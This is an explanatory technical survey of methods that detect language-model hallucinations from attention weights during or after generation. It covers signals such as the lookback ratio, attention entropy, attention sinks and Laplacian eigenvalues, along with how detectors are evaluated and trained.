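# Detecting and reducing hallucinations during text generation from attention patterns

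## Attention, hallucination and the monitoring loop

Attention-based hallucination detection is a family of methods for catching hallucinations while a language model is still writing them. Hallucinations are statements that are false or have no basis in the material the user supplied. As it writes, a model computes attention weights, which set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. A small classifier can use these weights during generation to estimate the risk that the current passage is a hallucination. Software around the model can then stop the generation, rewrite the passage or change how the model picks its next words.

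The main appeal of using attention patterns to detect hallucinations is speed, because the model already computes attention weights as it generates an answer. A common alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) considers this alternative unsuitable for real-time use because it requires repeated runs.

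### From tokens to attention rows

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each pass through its network, called a decoding step, produces one new token and adds it to the text. The next step uses the extended text, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later step.

The network contains many small parallel units called attention heads. At each step, a head compares the latest token with every token visible so far, including the latest token itself, and gives each a weight. The weights sum to one. The head then mixes information from the visible tokens in those proportions and passes the mixture on. The list of a head's weights for one step is called an attention row.

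Suppose a user supplies the text "Sales rose 9%" and asks for a paraphrase, and the model has so far written "Revenue grew". Counting each word as one token and leaving out the instruction, five tokens are visible. Two heads might produce these rows (the numbers are invented):

| | Sales | rose | 9% | Revenue | grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

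Head A places 0.75 of its weight on the source text, most of it on the figure that the next token should reproduce. Head B places 0.80 on the model's own words. Both rows could be normal, since heads do different jobs and Head B may be tracking grammar. A detector therefore needs to pick up departures from a head's usual pattern. If Head A's weight on the source dropped just as the model was about to write a number, that would be a reason to distrust the number.

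A head's attention map is its rows stacked in order, one for each token that attends. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023 that much of this research uses, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 rows at every step. With 1,000 tokens visible, that is about a million weights for each token generated. Detectors therefore reduce each row to one or two numbers, such as the lookback ratio, which compares a head's average weight on source tokens with its average weight on generated ones.

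### Contextual and factual hallucinations

A contextual hallucination is a statement that the supplied document, image or recording does not support. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from news summarisation. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was given a full article and wrote the sum "$100m (£64m)" in its summary, although the article contains no such sum. Errors of this kind were common in that model. When GPT-4o checked the model's summaries of 1,000 other news articles, 49.6% passed. The check counted any information missing from the article as an error, so a summary could fail by adding something true that the model had learned in training.

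A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world that a model makes from memory, with no source supplied. For example, a user asks who directed a film, and the model names the wrong person. Attention is less useful for detecting these errors because there is no source document for it to shift away from. Any information the model has about the film is stored in its trained parameters, and attention weights do not show what is stored there.

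Attention may still help detect factual errors. Frasca and colleagues compared a detector that uses only attention with one that also uses hidden states, the vectors that represent each token inside the model. The attention-only version did better on two tests of contextual hallucination. Adding hidden states clearly helped on arithmetic and on a test of biased pronoun resolution. On questions about films, which depend on factual recall, attention alone did about as well as the combination. It is less obvious why attention would help with factual recall than with contextual hallucination, where one plausible mechanism is that the model attends too little to the source.

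### The monitoring loop

A monitor repeats the same short cycle as the text grows. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, built a complete one for models that describe images, where the typical hallucination is an object that the picture does not contain. It runs as follows:

1. Read the attention rows of all heads at the current decoding step.
2. Compute features from them. HALMES takes each head's total weight on the image, plus four overall measures, such as the average weight on the prompt and how widely attention spreads.
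3. Score the features. HALMES pools those of the most recent tokens and passes them to a small neural network, the detector, whose output between 0 and 1 is the risk score.
4. Compare the score with a threshold.
5. Act if the score is too high. HALMES switches on contrastive decoding, which chooses the next token after subtracting the preferences of a deliberately impaired run of the model, for instance one with a distorted image.

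The third and fourth steps amount to flagging the input *x* when a scoring function *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *τ*, the rule given in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022). Because the threshold is separate from the scoring function, one detector can serve both a medical application that tolerates many false alarms and a chat application that tolerates few.

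Other responses are possible at the last step. The speech recogniser in *NPUsper* (2026) stops generating when attention jumps backwards in the recording. Chuang and colleagues have the model draft eight continuations and keep the one that their detector rates safest. They need whole continuations because the model computes the attention rows for a step before it picks a token, so every candidate for that position shares the same rows. A monitor therefore cannot use one step's attention to choose between "£50m" and "£64m". It can treat the step as risky, or it can let the model write several tokens along each path and compare the resulting rows.

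Monitors also differ in how much text they score at once. A token-level detector would ideally mark "$100m (£64m)" and leave the rest of the summary unmarked. Scoring a window, a short run of consecutive tokens, gives a steadier signal but shows less precisely where a hallucination starts and ends. Chuang and colleagues use windows of eight tokens and label a window as hallucinated if any part of it is. A response-level detector gives the entire summary one score. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) scores whole transcripts, averaging each feature over all decoding steps.

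That average can be completed only once the transcript is finished. The phrases "at inference time" and "on the fly" can mislead here, because neither implies that the detector can give a warning mid-sentence. In the translation literature, "on the fly" means that the detector works without a reference translation. A score that arrives after the last token can still be used to keep a bad output from the user, but it cannot prevent the model from basing later sentences on an invented sum.

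Scoring during generation is harder because the detector has only the text generated so far and no indication of which words to check. It might work if signs of hallucination appear early. Hu and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Attention was more diffuse in the tokens leading up to an invented object than in those leading up to a real one, and the difference grew closer to the noun.

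### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 windows, of which 100 contain a hallucination, and at some threshold produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall is the share of hallucinated windows that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound windows that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged windows that are hallucinated, here 80 of 170, or only 47%. If 20 of the 1,000 windows were hallucinated instead of 100, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to about 14%.

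All these numbers depend on the threshold, but two other measures summarise the detector across every threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated window gets a higher risk score than a random sound one, counting ties as half. In the example, AUROC is the share of the 90,000 such pairs that the detector puts in the right order. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. AUPR, which some papers call PR-AUC, averages precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the data, which is 10% in the table.

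AUPR figures from different datasets are nearly impossible to compare because AUPR depends on the proportion of positives in the data. Frasca and colleagues tested a simple baseline that uses the model's own token probabilities. On news summaries, scored token by token, positives are scarce, and the baseline reached an AUROC of 54.4% and an AUPR of 8.2%. On film questions, scored by whole response, positives are plentiful, and it reached an AUROC of 58.6% and an AUPR of 81.6%. The baseline performed poorly on both datasets despite the large difference in AUPR.

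AUROC can also mislead, because it depends on which spans of text are scored. Chuang and colleagues trained a detector on question answering and tested it on summaries. AUROC was 85.3% when annotations already marked where each hallucinated span began and ended, but 66.1% with sliding windows of eight tokens. Only the sliding-window setting resembles live use, where no spans have been marked in advance.

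The HALMES figures need similar care. On the image model Qwen3-VL-8B, the detector reached 86.4% recall, a false positive rate of 12.9%, an AUROC of 91.3% and an AUPR of 88.8%. In operation, however, it kept contrastive decoding on for roughly 70% of decoding steps, much more than the false positive rate alone would suggest. The two sets of numbers measure different things, because the detector learned from segments that end just before a noun, whereas live windows end anywhere, and a two-threshold rule determines when the intervention starts and stops.

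### Who can run a monitor

Every step of the loop requires access to the attention weights. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues separate model-based detectors, which use a model's internal features, from external ones, which judge the output with another model. Attention monitors are model-based. A model's operator can run one, and so can anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. Users of a closed model cannot, because they receive only text and sometimes token probabilities. Even the operator may have to change the software, because much serving software uses fused attention kernels, fast code that never writes out the attention map.

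A user who cannot see a closed model's attention could feed its text through an open model and read that model's attention instead. Chuang and colleagues trained their detector on text the model had written itself, arguing that its attention is more meaningful there than on text from elsewhere. If they are right, the open model's attention would be less meaningful on the closed model's text than on its own.

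### From machine translation to live monitors

The idea of detecting hallucinations from attention comes from machine translation, where it is easy to see which source words a model used. *Confidence through Attention* (Rikters and Fishel, 2017) turned attention into a confidence score for translations. The score helped filter out bad translations but correlated only weakly with human judgement. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) studied translations with no connection to the source sentence and reported "signatures in the attention matrix". In *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, Berard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019) described one such signature, in which a hallucinating model put almost all its attention on the token that marks the end of the source sentence. They saw the same pattern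 when they fed the model mismatched sentence pairs, and used it to clean their training data.

Heavy attention to the end token was a poor detector of hallucinations. For *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had professional translators annotate 3,415 German–English translations that one method or another had flagged as suspect. Nearly all those flagged for heavy attention to the end token were correct. A related measure, the share of source words that receive hardly any attention, worked well, but the model's own confidence in its output worked better. Guerreiro and colleagues also warned against assuming that attention reflects a model's reasoning. They then built an early version of the flag-and-act loop, which used model confidence rather than attention to flag suspect translations and replaced them with better alternatives. This raised the share of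 correct translations among those flagged from 33% to 85%.

Later work moved away from single hand-picked patterns. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues measured how far a translation's attention was from that of good translations, whatever form the difference took. Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, estimated how much each source word contributed to the output. They found that in hallucinations a few words dominated and the contributions barely changed from step to step. In 2024, *Lookback Lens* applied the approach to general-purpose language models, using a trained classifier that weighs all 1,024 heads at once instead of relying on a hand-picked pattern. In 2025, Frasca and colleagues replaced that simple classifier with a neural network that treats the attention between tokens as a graph. Detectors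 from 2026 also cover speech and images. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, look for heads that depart from their own normal behaviour, and HALMES and *NPUsper* act on the signal during generation.

The old translation signal has turned out to work well only on translations fully detached from their source. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) returned to the annotated German–English translations and tested a measure of attention concentration. Its AUROC reached 94.6% at the best layer for fully detached translations, but never exceeded 67.2% for those that kept some link to the source. On news summaries, a detector of the same family had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% to 74% for a trained text checker. The researchers'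 explanation is that a summariser can attend to the right words and still misstate their meaning.

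## Which attention signals to measure

An attention map is triangular because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Row *i* holds the weights that token *i* places on those tokens, and column *j* holds the weights that token *j* receives from itself and every later token. A row is complete as soon as the model computes it, but a column keeps growing until the response ends. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) separates statistics that summarise a row from statistics that summarise a column, and this difference largely determines what a live monitor can measure.

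Let *a*(*i*, *j*) be the attention weight from token *i* to token *j* in one head. The model computes row *i* of these weights when it processes token *i* to choose token *i* + 1. A signal taken from a token's own row is therefore available just after the model has chosen that token, so it can't prevent the token but can still be used to stop the rest of the sentence.

Most of the signals below give one number per head at every step. Most of the detectors pass these numbers to logistic regression, a classifier that converts their weighted sum into a probability.

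### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues designed the lookback ratio for contextual hallucinations. Their hypothesis was that a model inventing details attends less to the source and more to its own text. For one head at one step, let *S* be the mean weight per source token and *G* the mean weight per generated token. Then:

lookback ratio = *S* / (*S* + *G*)

A ratio of 0.5 means the average source token and the average generated token get the same weight. Suppose 100 source tokens share 0.60 of a head's attention and 20 generated tokens share the other 0.40. Then *S* is 0.006, *G* is 0.020, and the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.020) = 0.23. The ratio is low even though most of the attention goes to the source, because the source has five times as many tokens.

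Now suppose the model has written 200 tokens and the head still splits its attention 0.60 to 0.40. *G* falls to 0.002 and the ratio rises to 0.75. The head divides its attention exactly as before, but a detector that saw only the ratio would register a large shift towards the source. In general, a head that places a share *p* on *N* source tokens and the rest on *m* generated tokens has this ratio:

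*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*N*)

With *p* and *N* fixed, the ratio climbs towards 1 as *m* grows. Averaging per token is the right correction for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, since its ratio stays at 0.5 at any length, but it makes the ratio drift upwards for a head that keeps a fixed split between source and response. A classifier trained on short answers could rate late passages in long answers as safe just because they come late. Adding the raw share *p* or the position in the response as a feature would let the classifier correct for this.

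The ratio is undefined for the first generated token, because there are no earlier generated tokens to average. Chuang and colleagues count the latest token among the generated ones, but Frasca and colleagues leave out a token's weight on itself when they restate the formula. This difference matters most early in a response, when there are few generated tokens.

Chuang and colleagues found that accurate text went with more attention to the source in some heads and more attention to the response in others, so a high ratio does not always mean that the passage is sound. They suggest that the first kind of head keeps the text tied to the source and the second keeps it consistent with itself. Detection benefits from both kinds. In the test on summaries with annotated spans, keeping only the 100 heads most strongly of one kind cut AUROC from 85.3% to about 75%.

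The lookback ratio can be computed during generation, starting from the second generated token. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a window of tokens before scoring.

### Entropy and divergence from uniform attention

Attention entropy ignores where the source ends and the response begins. It measures only how widely a row spreads its weights. If *p*(*j*) is the weight on token *j*, the entropy is:

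*H* = −Σ *p*(*j*) log *p*(*j*)

Entropy is zero when one token gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, log *N*, when all *N* visible tokens get the same weight. The earlier sales report example has five visible tokens, so the maximum is log 5, or 1.61 in natural logarithms. Head A's entropy is 1.33, and Head B's is 1.24 because its attention is slightly more concentrated.

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far a row is from even attention. The measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Even attention gives every token a weight of 1/*N*, so the divergence is:

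Σ *p*(*j*) log [*p*(*j*) / (1/*N*)] = Σ *p*(*j*) log *p*(*j*) + log *N* × Σ *p*(*j*) = log *N* − *H*

The last step holds because the weights sum to one. Head A's divergence is 1.61 − 1.33 = 0.28, and Head B's is 0.37.

At any single step, then, entropy and divergence carry the same information, but they behave differently as the text grows, and no single correction for length suits every head. If a head always spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, its entropy stays at 2.30, but its divergence rises from 2.30 with 100 visible tokens to 4.61 with 1,000. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over a tenth of the visible tokens, the divergence stays at 2.30 and the entropy rises. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) divides entropy by log *N*, which puts every row on a scale from 0 to 1. The scaled value still changes with length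 for both heads, falling from 0.50 to 0.33 for the first and rising from 0.50 to 0.67 for the second.

Van Dijk gives two reasons why these measures might track hallucination. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its attention may spread out across tokens. A model may also concentrate its attention too heavily on misleading tokens and produce a confident error. Logistic regression can treat high divergence as a sign of hallucination in one head and low divergence as a sign in another, but it can't treat both extremes as signs in the same head because each head has only one coefficient.

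For each head, van Dijk averaged the divergence over all tokens in an answer and trained a classifier to predict whether the answer was correct. With Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC was 83.5% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 90.6% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA test used only 216 examples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AUROC ranged from 76.7% for Llama-3.2-3B to 94.5% for Qwen3-4B. Most of this evidence concerns wrong answers given from memory, so it supports using attention to detect factual hallucinations as well as contextual ones.

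Each row's entropy is available during generation, but van Dijk's results use the average over a finished answer. In a separate experiment, replacing the average with the highest value in the answer reduced AUROC on TriviaQA from 85.8% to 79.5%. A monitor that reacts to single spikes may therefore perform worse than the headline results. However, the signal was strongest on names and numbers, which are often the most important things to check.

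### Attention to the previous token

An even simpler signal is a single entry in the row, *a*(*i*, *i* − 1), which is the weight a token places on the previous token. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama-3.1 8B. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, the model said a falcon, but the correct answer was gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 placed a fairly high weight on the previous token through most of the answer, but the weight dropped sharply at "falcon".

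Attention to the immediately preceding token differed most between correct and incorrect answers. The difference was smaller one token further back and almost absent beyond that. It also nearly vanished when averaged over all heads in a layer, because most heads give the previous token little weight in any case. The proposed explanation is that attention to the previous token keeps a sentence coherent from word to word, and that when the model guesses, it relies more on what usually comes next and less on the immediate context.

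Their method, RAUQ, therefore picks one head per layer, the one with the highest average weight on the previous token. It then combines attention with the probability *P*(*i*) that the model gave to the token it chose. The confidence *c*(*i*) in each token depends partly on the confidence in the token before:

*c*(*i*) = *α* × *P*(*i*) + (1 − *α*) × *a*(*i*, *i* − 1) × *c*(*i* − 1)

For the first token, *c* is the token's probability. Suppose *α* is 0.2, the model gave the current token a probability of 0.9, and confidence in the previous token was 0.8. If the head places 0.6 of its weight on the previous token, the new confidence is 0.18 + 0.38 = 0.56. If that weight drops to 0.1, confidence falls to 0.24, even though the current token's probability is still 0.9. RAUQ averages the negative logarithm of these confidences over the answer and takes the highest result among the middle layers.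 The method needs no labelled training data.

The researchers used *α* = 0.2 for base models. For instruction-tuned models, they used *α* = 0.9 and replaced the token's probability with a measure based on the entropy of the model's predictions. The attention term's coefficient is then at most 0.1, so most of the score for these models comes from their certainty about the next word.

Vazhentsev and colleagues report a prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the most uncertain ones. Discarding at random scores zero. With Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413 over twelve datasets, compared with 0.069 for the self-attention score described next. Not all of this gap comes from attention to the previous token, because RAUQ also uses token probabilities. Most of the errors that RAUQ rated as low in uncertainty were common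 misbeliefs.

The attention weight is available during generation, but RAUQ uses the finished answer to choose which heads to measure. Choosing the heads in advance on a small validation set avoids this and gave similar average performance.

### Attention from a token to itself

The diagonal of the attention map holds each token's weight on itself. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, average the logarithms of these weights over all *m* tokens in the prompt and response:

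self-attention score = (1/*m*) × Σ log *a*(*i*, *i*)

The sum of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the attention map's determinant, a standard summary of a matrix. They then combine the scores of all heads in a layer. They argue that a model often encodes the truth even when it writes something false, so its tokens should interact differently in true and invented text.

This argument does not show whether hallucination should raise or lower the score, and later papers reach opposite conclusions. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) links hallucinations to higher scores. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that weaker self-attention may indicate hallucination, because strong self-attention suggests that the model is building coherently on its previous inference. Anyone who uses the score should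 check on labelled examples whether high or low values indicate hallucination in their model.

The score also depends on text length, even when the head's behaviour stays the same. If a head attended evenly to all visible tokens, token *i* would place 1/*i* of its weight on itself, and the score would be about −3.6 for a text of 100 tokens and −5.9 for one of 1,000.

On FAVA-Annotation, a set of passages in which people marked errors, the score reached an AUROC of 72.3% with layer 21 of Llama-2-7B. On summaries that Llama-2-7B itself had written in RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on supplied documents, the score reached only 54.2%. Sriramanan and colleagues found that performance could vary widely from one layer to the next.

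Much of this weakness comes from merging the heads' scores. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak et al., 2025) tested the self-attention score on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The merged score had an AUROC of 53.2%, barely better than guessing, while a trained classifier given each head's score separately reached 84.2%. One likely reason is that self-attention rises with hallucination in some heads and falls in others, so merging cancels out the changes. That could also explain why the papers disagree about whether self-attention rises or falls with hallucination.

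Each token's attention weight on itself is available as soon as the model processes the token. A live monitor could average this weight over a window, although the published results are for complete responses.

### Attention that a token receives

When a token first appears, its column contains only its attention weight on itself. Each later token adds one entry. Signals based on columns therefore measure how later text uses a token, and they are available only after the model has written that text.

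Ogasa and Arase assume that later tokens will ignore an unreliable word. For a text of *T* tokens, they compute the average attention that token *j* receives:

attention received = mean of *i* × *a*(*i*, *j*), for *i* from *j* to *T*

The attention weights in row *i* cover *i* tokens and sum to 1, so the average weight per token shrinks as the text grows. Multiplying each weight by *i* corrects for this. If attention were even, every product would equal 1, so a value above 1 means that a token gets more than an even share.

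The second feature is the entropy of the attention that each token receives. A token that gets strong attention from only a few others may belong to an invented phrase whose words mainly attend to one another. The third feature is the entropy of the token's own row in the attention matrix, divided by its maximum. A small neural network takes all three features from every head and labels each token as hallucinated or not.

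They tested this on RAGTruth, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct reading responses that other models had written. They report F1, a single score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. On descriptions of structured data, the method scored 55.3, compared with 50.4 for a version of Llama fine-tuned to mark hallucinated passages. On summaries, the best variant scored 44.5 and the fine-tuned model 41.6. On question answering, the fine-tuned model scored higher, 59.7 to 56.3.

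On structured data, attention received scored 54.2 by itself, only about a point below all three features together. Relying on it is a problem for live monitoring because it depends on later tokens. Row entropy is the only one of the three features available immediately, but the researchers did not report results for it alone, so it is unclear how well a live version would perform.

### Attention sinks

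Some tokens receive a great deal of attention whatever they say. The most common example of such an attention sink is the special marker at the very start of the text. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector, SinkProbe, that uses these sinks. It scores each token by the average weight it receives:

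sink score = mean of *a*(*i*, *j*), for *i* from *j* to *T*

SinkProbe keeps only the few highest scores for each head and does not record which tokens they belong to. It therefore evaluates a response as a whole and cannot identify which words are wrong.

The researchers suggest that a hallucinating model shifts from drawing on many parts of its input to relying mainly on what it learned in training. Heavy attention to sinks would be a sign of that shift. But a sink's influence also depends on its value vector, the information that a head copies from a token in proportion to the attention weight. A token with a small value vector contributes little even when it receives most of the attention. The sinks that mattered most to the classifier tended to have large value vectors. The researchers found a correlation and have not shown that sinks cause hallucinations.

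SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small margin. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 83.5%, compared with 82.7% for the next best method.

Sinks can also distort the lookback ratio. The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt. If the ratio counts the opening marker as part of the source, a head that attends mostly to the marker will have a high ratio even if it attends little to the document. Leaving the marker out of the source average would avoid this.

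A live monitor can still measure part of the sink signal. The weight that the current row places on the opening marker, *a*(*i*, 1), is available immediately, and Volodichev and colleagues include it among their statistics that take little computation. This weight doesn't capture sinks that form within the response, which seem to matter. SinkProbe improved markedly as the number of sinks per head rose from two to five, and the lower-ranked sinks were increasingly likely to be in the generated answer. A monitor could also keep a running average of the attention that each earlier token has received. A classifier trained on complete responses might be less accurate on these partial averages, so it would need training on unfinished text.

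### Laplacian eigenvalues

LapEigvals, the method that Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats each attention map as a network in which tokens are points and attention weights are links. The researchers suspected that hallucinations occur when a bottleneck disrupts the flow of information through this network. To look for bottlenecks, they used the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix, which describe how well the network is connected.

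The Laplacian here is *L* = *D* − *A*, where *A* is the attention map and *D* is a diagonal matrix of the average attention each token receives from itself and later tokens.

Eigenvalues usually take considerable work to compute, but here they can be read straight off the diagonal. The eigenvalues of *L* are the values of *λ* for which the determinant of *L* − *λI* is zero, where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because no token attends to later ones, *L* has only zeros above its diagonal. The first row of *L* − *λI* therefore has at most one non-zero entry, the one on the diagonal. Expanding the determinant along that row gives this entry times the determinant of a smaller triangular matrix, and the same step then applies again. For three tokens the result is:

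(*L*₁₁ − *λ*) × (*L*₂₂ − *λ*) × (*L*₃₃ − *λ*) = 0

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the eigenvalues are *L*₁₁, *L*₂₂ and *L*₃₃. Each equals the average attention a token receives minus its attention to itself.

An invented example shows how these values depend on later tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.0 | | | |
| Row 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
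| Row 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Row 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Eigenvalue after three tokens | −0.27 | 0.05 | 0 | |
| Eigenvalue after four tokens | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0 |

After three tokens, token 3 has received attention only from itself. The average attention it has received is 0.1, and subtracting its self-attention of 0.1 leaves an eigenvalue of zero. Token 4 then attends to it with a weight of 0.4, which raises the average to 0.25 and the eigenvalue to 0.15. The newest token always has an eigenvalue of zero, so a live monitor can't use this signal to assess a token until the model has generated at least one more.

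The example also shows that the eigenvalues capture only each token's sink score minus its self-attention, not how the whole network fits together. Binkowski and colleagues make this connection themselves in their 2026 paper on sinks.

The signal still works well on complete answers. LapEigvals takes the largest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them and feeds them to logistic regression. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUROC of 88.9% on TriviaQA, compared with 84.2% for separate self-attention scores from each head. On five of six datasets, it beat the other attention methods tested with that model.

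### Rapid variation of attention

An abrupt change in attention might also indicate a hallucination. The simplest way to measure such a change is to compare a head's current weight with its recent average. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried this with attention to the previous token. From the current weight, they subtracted either the average of the last five weights or the average of all earlier weights. They also tried dividing the current weight by the average of all earlier weights. Each variant helped on some datasets, but none was consistently better than the plain weight. All three can be computed during generation, but so far there is little reason to prefer them.

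It is unclear whether hallucination makes attention more variable. Xu and colleagues saw steady attention in hallucinated translations, which suggests that an unchanging pattern may be as much a sign of hallucination as an erratic one.

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) measures a different kind of variation, in work on models that call software tools. It treats attention as a network and checks whether tokens with strong links have similar hidden states. A mathematical transform splits the hidden states into smooth components, which change little between linked tokens, and high-frequency components, which change a lot. The signal is:

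high-frequency energy ratio = energy in the high-frequency components / total energy

Energy here means the squared size of the components, and "rapid" means differences between linked tokens, not changes over time. The paper treats a high ratio as a sign of noisy or incoherent representations. The measure needs hidden states as well as attention. It describes a whole sequence, so a live monitor would have to recalculate it as the text grew.

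### How much a live monitor gives up

The 2026 sink paper compared several signals on the same answers, which gives some idea of how much is lost by leaving out later tokens. These are the AUROC figures for Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters:

| Signal | TriviaQA | SQuADv2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention, heads merged | 65.9% | 64.1% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention, heads separate | 81.0% | 74.9% | 79.7% |
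| Lookback ratio | 86.6% | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 86.0% | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Sink scores | 87.8% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The lookback ratio, which needs no later tokens, comes within about a point of sink scores on TriviaQA and on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension dataset. It scores higher on GSM8K, but results there varied so much between test splits that the ranking means little. The choice between these signals seems to matter less than keeping the attention heads separate. The comparison used complete answers, so it does not show how well any of the signals would work partway through an answer.

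Volodichev and colleagues found a larger advantage for signals that use later tokens, in this case sink scores. They used Qwen3 models of four sizes to check answers on three datasets. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, sink scores beat a set of seven features that take less compute. On HaluBench, for instance, the 4-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 0.769 with sink scores and 0.631 with the other set. But the sink scores came from every head and gave the classifier 64 inputs, while the other set averaged each feature over at most 32 heads and gave the classifier only seven inputs. Some of the advantage may come from covering more heads.

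The lookback ratio from every head is a sensible starting point for live monitoring of text based on a supplied source. Adding the raw share of attention on the source helps counter the length drift. Row entropy and attention to the previous token are reasonable additions, especially when there is no source. Signals that use later tokens are better suited to a second check after a sentence or response is complete.

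| Signal | Formula in words | Granularity | Available during generation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | Mean weight per source token, divided by that mean plus the mean weight per generated token | Token or window | Yes, from the second generated token |
| Attention entropy | Spread of the weights in one row, sometimes divided by its maximum | Token or window | Yes |
| Divergence from uniform | Log of the number of visible tokens, minus the entropy | Token; tested on whole answers | Yes |
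| Attention to the previous token | Weight that a token places on the one before it | Token; tested on whole answers | Yes, if the heads are chosen in advance |
| Self-attention score | Average log of each token's weight on itself | Token; tested on whole responses | Yes, as a running average |
| Weight on the opening marker | Weight that the current row places on the first token | Token | Yes |
| Change from recent average | Current weight minus, or divided by, its recent average | Token; tested on whole answers | Yes, after a few tokens |
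| Attention received | Average weight from a token itself and later tokens, adjusted for the number of visible tokens | Token | Only after later tokens |
| Entropy of attention received | How evenly a token's incoming attention is spread over later tokens | Token | Only after later tokens |
| Sink score | Average weight from a token itself and later tokens; highest few kept per head | Whole response | Only partial values |
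| Laplacian eigenvalue | Average attention received, minus attention to itself | Whole response | Only partial values; zero for the newest token |
| High-frequency energy ratio | Share of hidden-state energy that varies sharply between linked tokens | Whole sequence | Only by recalculating over the text so far |

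## Labelling data and training the detector

A detector that combines hundreds of attention heads has to learn from examples which attention patterns go with hallucination. First, the model to be monitored writes a large set of responses. A person or a stronger model marks the unsupported passages, and a script converts those marks into labels for tokens or windows. Developers then extract the attention features, fit a classifier and test it on responses held out from training. Fitting takes little computation, and Chuang and colleagues trained their classifiers on an ordinary CPU. Labelling accounts for most of the expense and introduces many of the errors.

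### Generating and marking responses

Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Each question came with a document containing the answer, placed between two irrelevant ones. The prompts asked for correct responses, so the model made any errors without being told to. About half of the summaries and a third of the answers contained something the source did not support.

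The researchers decided against using HaluEval, an existing dataset that pairs sound responses with wrong ones that GPT-3.5 generated on request, because the two kinds of text come from different sources. A classifier could score well by recognising the source, and it would then be useless on a single model's output. Generating all the responses with one model, in the same way, removes that shortcut.

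GPT-4o labelled the responses, at a total cost of about $28. It received the source, a reference answer and the model's response, and had to explain its reasoning, give a verdict and then list the exact phrases that were wrong.

RAGTruth is a larger human-annotated dataset, in which annotators marked the exact characters of hallucinated spans in nearly 18,000 responses from six models. Ogasa and Arase report at least one hallucination in 29% of question-answering responses, 30% of news summaries and 69% of business descriptions written from structured records. The annotators also noted whether each span contradicted the source or added to it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. Subtle contradictions were very rare. In the test set's business descriptions, they account for 41 of 7,334 hallucinated tokens.

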